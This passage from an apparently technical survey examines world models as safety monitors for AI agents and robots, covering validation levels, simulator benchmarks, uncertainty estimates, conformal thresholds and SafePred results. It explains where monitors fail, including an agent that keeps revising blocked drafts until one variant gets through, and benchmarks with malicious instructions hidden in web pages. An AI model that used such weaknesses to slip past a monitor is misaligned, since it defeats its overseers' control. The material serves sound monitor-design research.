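The test of the lower levels used two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), which each generate a video of the road from a given start and a commanded path. It used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, including curves, starts and stops. A separate network estimated from each generated video which manoeuvre the car had performed and what path it had taken.

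The researchers scored appearance with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which compares the statistical features of generated clips with those of real ones. FVD doesn't measure whether a clip shows what the command should have produced.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| A version of FVD more sensitive to motion errors (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
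| Share of videos that show the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of videos that end within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Longest time within the error band | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista is the model mentioned earlier whose videos looked better but followed commands less well. Both models passed L1 because their videos matched the command more often than the one time in eight expected by chance. That threshold is so low that Vista passed even though two-thirds of its videos showed a manoeuvre other than the one commanded.

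The error band in the last row is 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane. This limit is generous because the researchers averaged the error over all the clips and over the whole time since the start. If the error grows steadily from zero, it ends at about twice the average, so after 3.2 seconds Epona's simulated car would be roughly a full lane's width from where it should be, and further in some clips. Changing the band affects the models' times more than their ranking. With a 3-metre band, Vista lasted 2.8 seconds, while Epona stayed within the band for the whole measured period.

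Neither model earned L2. The horizon test compared the car's path with the command, not with a real car's measured motion, and nobody tested whether the models could detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs. The experiment also didn't cover L3 (the attribution of failures) or L4 (agreement with real outcomes). Oefinger and colleagues explain that more computing power can't supply the missing evidence, which has to come from outside the model.

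Their measuring network had an average error of 0.77 metres on real clips, which is small compared with the difference between the models. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Vista's videos came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves. Two models are enough to show that videos can look realistic without following instructions closely, but not how often this happens. Larger experiments have had similar results. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared seven world models on eight robot tasks in more than 324,000 simulated runs, and concluded that long-run consistency and controllability matter more than short-term realism when developers use a model to evaluate policies.

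The ladder is a proposal, and its designers say they have not yet tested whether the levels are sufficient or in the right order. For a monitor, the weak point is L4, which requires a correlation between simulated and real outcomes. The usual way to measure that correlation is to compare the success rates of whole policies.

### Simulated robots and real ones

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, trained a video model on recordings from many kinds of robot and let policies act inside it. The policy chooses a movement, the model generates the next frames, and the policy reacts to them. At the end, the language model GPT-4o judges from a sample of the frames whether the robot completed its task.

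The researchers compared the resulting success rates with those from a conventional software simulator. The video model ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated success for actions like those in its training data and overestimated it for unfamiliar ones. A monitor with the same bias would be too strict about routine actions and too lenient about unfamiliar ones, a serious flaw in a component meant to catch unusual harm.

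The later version of the work, *WorldGym* (2026), compared simulated success rates with those of real robots and found a correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which reuses part of the test, describes it as 17 tasks with ten starting images each and three policies. In WorldGym each policy had one run per starting image, so its simulated success rate on each task rested on ten runs. The judge's accuracy is also uncertain, as Wan and colleagues found no measurement of it on generated video. For a different system, GE-Sim 2.0, they report that a judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between generated and recorded video, which the system's developers blame on visual errors introduced by the world model. Jeon, Ye and colleagues, in *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video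 World Models*, try to limit the effect of such errors on the results by using a judge that follows a rubric.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest comparison with dedicated real trials in this group. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded. The whole study included over 1,600 trials on real robots.

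The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low. The team scored the rankings by mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, they identified the other policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. They then averaged these differences over all the policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time and the simulator predicts 40%, 30% and 20%, the violation is 0 and the correlation is 1, even though every prediction is half the true value.

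The team then used image editing to add new backgrounds, toys and objects to the scenes, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would reduce performance the most and a stray toy the least. Across the four kinds of change, the rank violation was 0.06 and the correlation was 0.86, but four points are very few for a correlation. All the policies the team compared did so badly on unfamiliar objects that they were hard to tell apart.

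In another experiment, closer to a monitor's work, the team generated hazardous scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards, but it does not show how often the simulator misses them. To estimate that, the team would also have to rebuild scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely and count how often the real robot behaved unsafely. The simulator also made the kind of errors that could hide a hazard, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

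### From ranking policies to judging one action

A company could use results like these to choose between two versions of its office agent. Suppose version A leaks private data in 10 of 1,000 drafts and version B in 50. A world model forecasts the right number of leaks for each version, but every leak it forecasts is in a clean draft. The model ranks the versions correctly, but it would be useless as a monitor. With version A, it would block 10 clean drafts and pass the other 990, including all 10 that leak.

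In a total, a wrongly forecast leak in one draft offsets a missed leak in another, but the missed leak still leaves an employee's illness on the public site. A bias that affects all policies equally also does not change their ranking, but it can move a single action's score across the blocking threshold.

Another difference is that the policies in a ranking test usually have no chance to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Wan and colleagues argue that ranking can tolerate some average error, whereas a checker that decides at run time whether an action may proceed must have no region of errors that a search could find. An agent that keeps revising a blocked draft is carrying out such a search, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the monitor wrongly passes one harmful variant in 100 and the agent tries 50 unrelated variants, the chance that at least one gets through is 39%. The agreement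 rates that Wan and colleagues collected all came from candidates that nobody had selected to fool the checker.

A simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a new policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models.

A validation test for a monitor has to compare individual outcomes. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for robots in *WorldOracle*. They recorded 335 real episodes, with two kinds of robot and with human hands, of picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. A world model receives the first image and the exact recorded movements, then generates a video of what should happen next. Because both videos start from the same image and follow the same movements, every difference between them counts as an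 error by the model.

The human-operated episodes last about two minutes and contain several attempts. About 40% of these attempts fail, so a model that always predicted success would have an error rate of about 40%.

Duan and colleagues give separate scores for physical correctness, spatial alignment, the appearance of the area around the action, and how consistent the robot's motion is across cameras. For physical correctness, a vision-language model checks the predicted end of each attempt against statements about the real end, such as whether the gripper holds the cup. Spatial alignment measures whether the arms and objects follow their real paths. The table shows results on one robot, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the first 30 seconds and for the full episode.

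| World model | Physical correctness, 30 s | Physical correctness, full | Spatial alignment, 30 s | Spatial alignment, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRASim | 56 | 42 | 54 | 38 |
| Ctrl-World | 51 | 38 | 57 | 29 |
| DreamDojo | 53 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53 | 33 | 67 | 25 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73 | 60 | 81 | 73 |

Every model got worse as the rollout grew longer, so a test that stopped at 30 seconds would have overstated the accuracy of all of them. GE-Sim 2.0 did far better than the others. Over full episodes, it placed the robot's arms almost perfectly across the three cameras, scoring 97, but it scored only 60 for what happened to the objects. A model can therefore satisfy L1 of the admissibility ladder by following commands and still show a gripper holding fruit that the real gripper missed.

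The same pattern appears in a different split of the data, where a policy chose the movements instead of a person. GE-Sim 2.0 followed the movements more accurately, scoring 79 on spatial alignment to IRASim's 52, but its forecasts of the outcome were no better. It scored 57 for physical correctness and IRASim scored 62, a difference within the margin of error.

People preferred the same video as WorldOracle's metrics in 88% to 93% of paired comparisons. Each attempt can have several statements to check, and a model may get only some of them right, so a physical correctness score of 60 doesn't mean that the model forecast 60% of attempts correctly. The score also combines failures that the model showed as successes with successes that it showed as failures. Only the first kind of error leads to missed harm, so anyone using GE-Sim 2.0 in a monitor would have to separate the two. The recordings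 already contain the data needed to do this.

An office test can follow the same design with much less effort, because testers can restore the copy of the site to its starting state within seconds and publish the same file again. A test that involves spilt water can't be reset that quickly.

### World models that a language model writes

Writing an explicit world model by hand for every new situation takes a long time, so developers may ask a language model to do it. People can inspect the result, and a program can check it for internal errors. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model that passes such checks also describes the right situation.

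Researchers gave five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, written descriptions of situations and asked for a formal model of each. Each formal model had to list the participants, the possible states and actions, the probability of each change of state, and what each participant could observe. Nine of the situations were games with known rules, for which the researchers had written reference models. Each language model tried each game three times, which produced 135 formal models.

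A mechanical audit, which checked among other things that the probabilities added up to 1 and that the states and actions were consistent, passed 134 of the 135 generated models. Only 28 of these matched the reference exactly. To measure partial agreement, the researchers first aligned states and actions that differed only in name or order. They then calculated coverage, the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduced, and precision, the share of the generated structure that the reference justified. The F1 score, which combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect match, had an average of 0.366 and a median of 0.178.

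In simulation terms, almost every model passed verification, but most did badly at validation. Repeating the request did not make the results reliable either, since only 4 of the 45 pairings of language model and game produced an exact match all three times.

In the games, the usual error was adding extra structure. All 27 models that Claude Opus 5 produced passed the audit, but they had the lowest average F1 score, 0.171. Its model of one bidding game had 101 states and included bids that the instructions ruled out. In 11 open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five language models instead left out most of what the researchers expected, though most of what they wrote was justified.

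Omissions from a generated world model are a more obvious danger to a monitor than additions. If a model of the publishing tool has no state in which a hidden column survives, the monitor will never forecast the leak. Additions can be dangerous too. An imaginary hazard only causes a false alarm, but a language model can also invent a remedy. A "withdraw report" action that recovers every copy, for example, would make publication look reversible when it is not.

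These figures probably overstate the number of real errors, because two people can describe the same game with different numbers of states and the comparison penalises some of these harmless differences. But the comparison stops after three steps, so it can miss later errors. Djaffal and colleagues did not measure whether the differences led to worse decisions. The open-ended situations may have no single right answer. In one, a robot in Riyadh must arrange the seating for a dinner after receiving conflicting wishes about mixing men and women. When the country was named, one language model wrote a version with five possible endings and another wrote one with two, and comparing them with a reference cannot show which is better.

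All 135 game models passed the study's automatic checklist of required content, so a checklist like that would not have caught the problem. A company that has a language model write its conversion table should instead test each line of the table by carrying out the listed action on the copy of the site. It should also try actions and file types that the table doesn't mention, because testing only the existing lines can't reveal a missing one.

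### A world model inside an agent

An agent without a written model may still act as if it expected certain consequences. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer some of these expectations from the agent's choices and certify the accurate ones.

The method tests one transition at a time. Suppose that when an agent publishes a draft, the tool drops the hidden column 90% of the time. A tester offers the agent a choice between two goals, having the tool drop the column in exactly eight of ten publications or in exactly nine. The agent's first action shows which goal it has chosen. An agent with an accurate expectation chooses nine over eight, because nine is about twice as likely, and also chooses nine over ten.

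In general, r + 1 successes in n attempts are more likely than r if the probability of success is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). The method therefore estimates the probability implied by the agent's choices as (r + 0.5)/(n + 1), where r is the number at which the agent stops preferring r + 1 to r. In the example, r is 9 and n is 10, so the estimate is 9.5/11, or 86%. More attempts give a finer estimate.

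Agents don't always choose perfectly. Let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving these goals falls short of the best possible chance. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Lu and colleagues prove that for a certified transition

|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

When P = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is within 4.7 percentage points of the truth for ten attempts and within 0.6 points for 100.

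To issue the certificate, the tester must already know the true probability, from measurements or a trusted simulator. The algorithm checks whether that probability lies in the range that the agent's choices imply. Watching the agent alone would not be enough, because Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks nearly ideal.

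The method was tested on small artificial worlds. One was a maze with 625 positions, where a key and a door were placed at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently found a near-optimal route to the key and the door. When it went for the pen and paper, it often got stuck in loops.

This evidence is stronger in one respect than evidence from probes that decode a chess position from a network, because it concerns expectations that the agent's choices depend on. But the theorem assumes an agent that sees the complete state of the world and always acts the same way in the same circumstances, and few office agents do either. It also requires an agent that pursues goals on request, so testers couldn't apply it directly to a monitor that outputs only "allow" or "block". If they have already measured how often the tool drops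 hidden columns, they can give the monitor that figure instead of relying on its estimate.

The method is most useful for checking that an agent understands a few critical steps, such as what happens when it presses "publish". Lu and colleagues make no claim about uncertified transitions, because an agent that fails on one may have a wrong world model or may have planned badly with a correct one.

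## Uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar cases

Tests on a copy of the site show how often a monitor was right about the drafts that testers chose, but the agent will eventually propose something different, which the monitor will also have to judge. Developers would therefore like the world model to output with each forecast a second number that rises when the forecast is unreliable, so that the monitor can hold the draft for a person to review. There are several ways to compute this number, and each misses some kinds of error.

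### Measuring what a model has not learned

A standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks make similar forecasts where data are plentiful, because they have to fit the same outcomes. Where data are missing, their forecasts can differ, and this disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty.

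A useful measure must not confuse disagreement with randomness in the environment. Suppose four networks each forecast the probability p that a hidden column will appear on the published page. The uncertainty within one forecast is H(p) = −ln(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.69 for even odds. The disagreement is then

D = H(average forecast) − average of the four H values.

| File | Four forecasts | Average | D |
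|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar text report | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.00 |
| File that the tool converts unpredictably | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Unfamiliar spreadsheet | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The last two files have the same average forecast. The networks all give even odds for the unpredictable file, and more data would not change that. Their forecasts for the spreadsheet differ because they learned different things from data that barely cover it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a version of this measure for continuous states in UNISafe, a safety filter for robots.

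A method that needs less computation trains a single network to output a spread around its forecast. In theory this spread measures aleatoric uncertainty, because training widens it where similar situations had different outcomes. It can also grow on unfamiliar inputs. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used it to detect failures by a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. They trained a world model only on successful runs and flagged any run in which the spread became unusually large. The monitor caught 95% of failed runs and passed 88% of normal ones. These figures are averages over repeated splits of a very small data set, with nine failed runs and seven normal ones in each evaluation. In one failed run the spread rose before the robot dropped the cable and returned to normal once the cable was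 out of view, so a monitor that checked the spread only at the end would have missed the failure.

A density estimate measures how common an input is in the training data. Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated car whose training data contained only safe drives. A filter that judged familiarity from the predicted state alone recognised 56% of the unsafe states. A density estimate that also covered the action recognised 87%, and ensemble disagreement recognised 95%. A world model that receives an unfamiliar action often predicts a familiar-looking state, so a filter that checks only the predicted state can miss the problem. An office monitor that checks whether the forecast web page looks normal would have the same weakness.

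Five runs of one language model are not an ensemble, because they share all their weights. They can repeat the same error about the publishing tool, and they differ only because the model samples words at random. Five models from different developers would be better, although all five may have learned from the same out-of-date manual.

### Narrow error bars around a wrong answer

Every member of an ensemble can make the same mistake if they share a wrong structure. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to include this kind of error when fitting a simulation to measurements. An observation z at input x becomes

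z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the model's output with parameters θ, and ε is measurement error. The extra term δ is the model discrepancy, the error that remains even with the best possible parameters. Ordinary fitting leaves it out.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, use a simple example to show that this omission can make estimates biased and overconfident. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, gives figures for the example, an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The machine would deliver 0.65x without friction, but friction reduces its output to 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). An analyst who ignores friction fits a straight line, βx, to measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4 to estimate β, whose true value is 0.65.

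| Measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation | Distance from 0.65, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | Infinite |

More data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer, and the error carries over to predictions. At an effort of 6, the line fitted to 91 measurements predicts 3.43 units of work, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.29 to 3.57, but the machine delivers 3.00.

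A model of the office can fail in the same way. Suppose a hand-written model of the publishing tool has a single parameter, the share of hidden columns that survive conversion. The company has records of 1,800 text reports, none of which kept the hidden column, and 200 spreadsheets, half of which did. The fitted rate is 5%, give or take one percentage point, which is too high for text reports and far too low for spreadsheets, where the real risk is 50%. Another 10,000 records in the same proportions would shrink the margin to 0.4 points without moving the estimate. An ensemble would not help either, because models fitted to different random halves of the records would all give about 5%.

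O'Hagan then adds the discrepancy term to the machine example as a flexible curve δ fitted to the data. Predictions within the tested range become accurate and improve with more data. The measurements contain no information about the curve outside that range, so extra measurements between 0 and 4 do little to improve a prediction at 6. The prediction intervals there are wide and may still not be wide enough. The slope also stays uncertain, because for any slope some δ can make up the difference. According to O'Hagan, only better prior knowledge of the discrepancy can fix this, such as knowing that the losses are zero at zero effort and then grow.

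The office equivalent is an engineer who fits a separate rate for each file type, knowing that the tool uses a different routine for each. The data were already available, but someone had to suspect that file type mattered.

### Treating unfamiliarity as a failure

UNISafe builds on an earlier filter called LatentSafe, which relies on a world model but ignores the model's uncertainty. In one test, a simulated robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block on the bottom one. The world model learns from 3,000 recorded attempts, some of which failed. It predicts in a latent space built from camera images and the arm's position readings. A classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ, which is negative if the blocks have fallen.

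LatentSafe then uses rollouts of the world model to train a safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure from a given state even if it acts as well as possible to avoid failure from then on. The same training produces a fallback policy for avoiding failure. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and looks up its value. If the value is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

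With this design, rollouts can be too optimistic about situations missing from the data. Seo and colleagues show a simulated car driving into a forbidden zone that the training data did not cover. The world model predicts that the car jumps to a safe spot elsewhere, rather than predicting a failure.

UNISafe adds an ensemble that predicts the next latent state and computes its disagreement u for every predicted step. If ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ a positive constant, the margin becomes

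min{ℓ, κ(ε − u)}.

The new margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the disagreement exceeds ε. Because the safety value now depends on this margin, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not avoid entering unfamiliar ones. For the office agent, the equivalent would be a rule that treats the lack of a reliable forecast for a page as a violation in itself.

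Seo and colleagues tested the filters from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps on which the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained on successes only, with all failures treated as unfamiliar | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with a density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
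| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

With UNISafe, the robot failed half as often as it did with no filter and a third less often than with LatentSafe. It still failed one time in five, and UNISafe intervened on more than a third of all steps. The version that used ordinary variance failed slightly less often, but that measure mixes randomness with lack of knowledge, and the robot ran out of time in 28% of attempts. An office would soon abandon a monitor that held 28% of drafts indefinitely, even if it were safe. The result for training on successes also suggests that a detector of unfamiliar cases cannot replace examples of known failures.

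The filter's performance depends heavily on the threshold ε. In the simulated car experiment, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased detection to 96%, but reduced the share of safe states that the filter accepted from 93% to 85%.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which needs only a set of familiar cases that played no part in training. Suppose testers at the office have nine routine drafts, with uncertainty scores, in order, of 0.08, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.41. The company will accept unnecessary holds on a share α = 0.2 of routine drafts. With N calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position

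⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.26.

If the next routine draft is exchangeable with the nine, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. A score above 0.26 must take one of the top two places, so the chance of an unnecessary hold is at most 2 in 10. Under this condition, the bound holds for any network and any distribution of scores.

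A smaller α requires more drafts. For α = 0.05, the formula gives position 10, but there is no tenth score, so no finite threshold provides the guarantee. The company would need at least 19 drafts for this α.

The 20% is also an average over all the sets of nine drafts that the testers might have collected. Any single set has about a 7% chance of producing a true rate of unnecessary holds above 40%. With 99 drafts, the true rate would usually be between 12% and 28%.

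The steps of a robot's run depend on each other and are not exchangeable, so UNISafe gives each run a single score. The score is a level that all but a small, chosen share of the run's steps stay below. UNISafe then ranks the runs by score to set the threshold. At least a fraction 1 − α of new familiar runs will have nearly all their steps below the threshold.

All of this limits how often familiar cases trigger the detector:

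P(flagged | familiar) ≤ α.

The calibration guarantee limits how many familiar drafts the monitor holds, but it puts no limit on P(passed | unfamiliar), which matters more for missed harm. If a faulty program gave every draft a random score, a large calibration set with α = 0.05 would still produce a threshold that held about 5% of familiar drafts, but the monitor would also pass about 95% of unfamiliar ones. The detector's catch rate for unfamiliar cases depends on how well the score separates them from familiar ones, and the calibration set can't be used to check this because it contains no unfamiliar cases. Testers could collect some, such as spreadsheets with hidden columns, but the resulting catch rate would apply only to cases of that kind.

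A low uncertainty score does not mean that the forecast is right. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be imprecise or biased even on familiar transitions, and that their guarantee covers the detector but not the safety of the whole filter. A flag is also weak evidence that a draft is unfamiliar if unfamiliar drafts are rare, because most flagged drafts will then be familiar.

The guarantee about familiar cases fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration set. Ward and colleagues set thresholds meant to pass 85% of normal runs. Their own score passed 88% on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points across different splits of the data. Five simpler scores borrowed from other work passed between 65% and 87% on average. The researchers attribute these results to the small number of normal runs, and warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors or changed operator behaviour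 would also undermine the guarantee. In the office, the agent itself can cause such a change, because the drafts it rewrites after a block will differ from those that testers collected.

### Uncertainty that fades while the error grows

Ensemble disagreement measures uncertainty about a single predicted step. A monitor that forecasts many steps ahead must detect when the whole rollout has gone wrong, and designers often assume that disagreement will rise as errors build up. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on the latent world model used in Dreamer, a family of learning agents.

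The researchers trained the world model five times on each of four simulated movement tasks, including a running cheetah and a hopping robot. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state. For each trained model, they picked the ten starting states where the ensemble's predictions differed least and the ten where they differed most, then ran the world model forward 50 steps from each. An extra decoder converted the latent states into body positions. The researchers then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulated ones.

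The position error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. After a familiar start, the disagreement stayed low throughout. After an unfamiliar start, it began high but soon fell to the level of the familiar rollouts, even though the error kept growing. Anyone who looked only at the disagreement would have concluded that the forecast was becoming more accurate.

Berger and colleagues explain this by an attractor effect, in which the latent state drifts towards regions that the training data cover well. The ensemble members agree there, even though the real body is somewhere else. By contrast, a comparison model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds produced visibly unstable and highly uncertain rollouts in unfamiliar cases. The evidence for the drift is qualitative, based on two-dimensional plots of the latent states, and the researchers present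 it as an observation. The AI weather model FourCastNet similarly predicted that unusually strong storms would weaken towards the range in its training data.

The drift also led the world model to consistently overestimate the rewards that actions would earn, probably because the well-covered regions came from an agent that had learned to do the task well. A monitor trained mostly on successful publications could also be too optimistic.

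These results only partly weaken the case for UNISafe. UNISafe checks the disagreement at every step and treats any value above the threshold as a failure, so a later return to familiar states does not cancel the alarm. A monitor that used the rollout's average or final disagreement would lose that alarm. But the rollouts that started from familiar states are a problem for UNISafe too, because their errors grew even though the disagreement never rose much at any step.

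One remedy is to update the model's latent state with a new image at each step. When Berger and colleagues did this, the model's predictions stayed accurate from familiar starting points and improved from unfamiliar ones. They doubt that better uncertainty estimates alone will solve the problem, which they suspect comes from how these models learn their latent states. They did not test language models, but an office monitor can also use new observations by forecasting one action, letting the agent carry it out on an internal copy, and reading the result before forecasting the next.

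### Calibrated predictions from images

Another approach leaves the rollout unchanged and corrects the final probability. Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs, so that, for example, about 90% of the cases forecast as 90% safe turn out to be safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) develops predictors that use a short series of camera images to estimate the chance that a vehicle or other system will be safe a set number of steps later. It tests them on a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and small physical cars that steer by camera.

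Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting forecasts into bins, finding the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of cases that were actually safe, and averaging the gaps. For one racing-car predictor forecasting 180 steps ahead, correction on held-out data reduced this error from 0.139 to 0.009. Calibration was harder for the physical cars, where one predictor's error at 90 steps fell only from 0.33 to 0.21.

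Mao and colleagues used conformal prediction to bound the remaining gap. Within each bin, they repeatedly drew random groups of cases, computed the gap for each group, and used one of the largest gaps as the bound. The bounds were meant to hold 95% of the time and held in 96% to 99% of tests. For the racing car, they averaged 0.09, so a forecast of a 95% chance of safety corresponds to an interval from 86% to 100%. That may be precise enough for deciding whether to slow a car down, but it is far too wide for a company that will accept only one leak in 100 harmful drafts.

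The bound also applies only to the average of a bin, not to individual cases, so it can hide large errors. The single-rate model of the publishing tool gives every file a 5% chance of leaking. That forecast is perfectly calibrated over the 2,000 recorded files, because 100 of them leaked, but it is 45 percentage points too low for each spreadsheet. Testers would find this error through calibration only if they checked spreadsheets separately.

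Good calibration does not make a predictor good at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. When the predictors had to answer either "safe" or "unsafe", the one with the best overall score on the racing car labelled 18% of unsafe outcomes safe at 60 steps and 36% at 180 steps.

Part of the difficulty is that some of the predictors forecast a future image and pass it to an evaluator trained on real images to recognise unsafe scenes. For the racing car, the evaluator classified unsafe scenes as safe in 0.4% of cases on normal images and in 53% on badly distorted forecast images. Mao and colleagues reduced the 53% to 7% by adjusting the evaluator for each forecast image. They made altered copies of the image, such as rotated or shifted ones, and tuned the evaluator until its output was consistent and confident across all of them. The improvement was smaller in the other two systems.

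The office monitor has the same handover, since its privacy rules apply to the world model's description of a page, not to the page itself. Testers who try the rules only on real pages learn little about how the rules work on vague or slightly wrong descriptions.

### Hazards the model cannot represent

Mao and colleagues limit their method to hazards that show up in the sensor data, such as a car leaving its lane in view of a camera. This excludes hazards such as stress inside an aircraft's wing, which a camera cannot record. Calibration cannot reveal a hazard that the model has no way to represent, as with the hidden pedestrian in the example from Ma and colleagues.

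If the monitor's description of a draft has no field for hidden columns, two drafts that differ only in a hidden column get identical descriptions. The world model then makes the same forecast for both. The networks in an ensemble also disagree by the same amount on both, and the density estimate is the same, so no threshold on any of these numbers can separate the drafts. Calibration can at best set the shared risk estimate to the average of the two drafts' actual risks.

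If files with hidden columns tend to be unusually large, a detector may flag them because of the file size in the description, even though the description omits the columns. Checking the original file before the monitor compresses it into a description is safer. A short script can list every kind of object in the file and hold the draft if the description leaves any out. The script does not need to predict what the publishing tool will do with those objects.

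Ma and colleagues propose that a world model should pass its unsupported assumptions to the safety mechanism along with its forecast. Before acting, the system would check whether its observations are recent, whether the model applies to the situation, whether evidence supports the stated risk, and whether a backup is available. If a check fails, the system could change the action, gather more information, wait, or abandon it. They present this as a direction for research and report no experiments.

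| Assumption behind the forecast | Check before publishing | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The publishing tool is the version that testers tried | Compare version numbers | Hold the draft until testers have repeated the trials |
| Only staff can open the destination folder | Read the current folder settings | Update the state and forecast again |
| The draft contains only objects that the description covers | List the objects in the original file | Publish to the copy of the site and inspect the page |
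| Someone can withdraw the page | Confirm that the destination is internal | Ask a person to decide |

The last row matters most for the public site. Ma and colleagues advise gathering more observations or waiting if something critical is still uncertain before an irreversible action. The company could reasonably set a much lower uncertainty threshold for public destinations than for internal ones, because a wrong public release can't be undone, while a wrong hold on an internal draft delays it by an hour.

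Designers can also search for missing variables in advance. Ma and colleagues suggest that language models could propose hazards to examine with a world model, although the probability of each hazard would still need observational evidence. They also describe a test of whether a possible outcome matters. The designer removes the outcome from the forecast, keeps everything else fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. The designer also has to specify where the removed probability goes. For example, a forecast might give "hidden column visible" a 3% probability. If moving that 3% to "clean page" changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe", the monitor needs a variable for hidden columns.

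These measures work best for facts about files and software, which a script can read. A former colleague's memory of who was off sick isn't recorded in any file or folder setting, so every check in the table would succeed and every model in the ensemble could predict the same low risk.

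## Experiments on monitors for software agents

A company that deploys an agent mainly wants to know whether the agent does less harm with the monitor switched on. To measure this, developers of monitors usually give an agent a set of risky tasks, with and without the monitor, and count the violations. The result of such an end-to-end trial depends on the rules, the threshold and the agent's reaction to a block as well as the world model, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from the world model's forecasts.

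### SafePred and delayed harm

SafePred uses a language model to forecast the short-term and long-term effects of each action. If it blocks an action, the agent must revise its whole plan before proposing another. The agent has a limited number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm consists of desktop tasks in which the agent may meet malicious instructions or cause harm through its own bad decisions. WASP hides malicious instructions in web pages.

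| Monitor | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 55% | 63% |
| None, but the agent sees the rules | 92% | 17% | 89% | 62% |
| HarmonyGuard, a reactive monitor | 93% | 24% | 93% | 76% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 98% | 98% |

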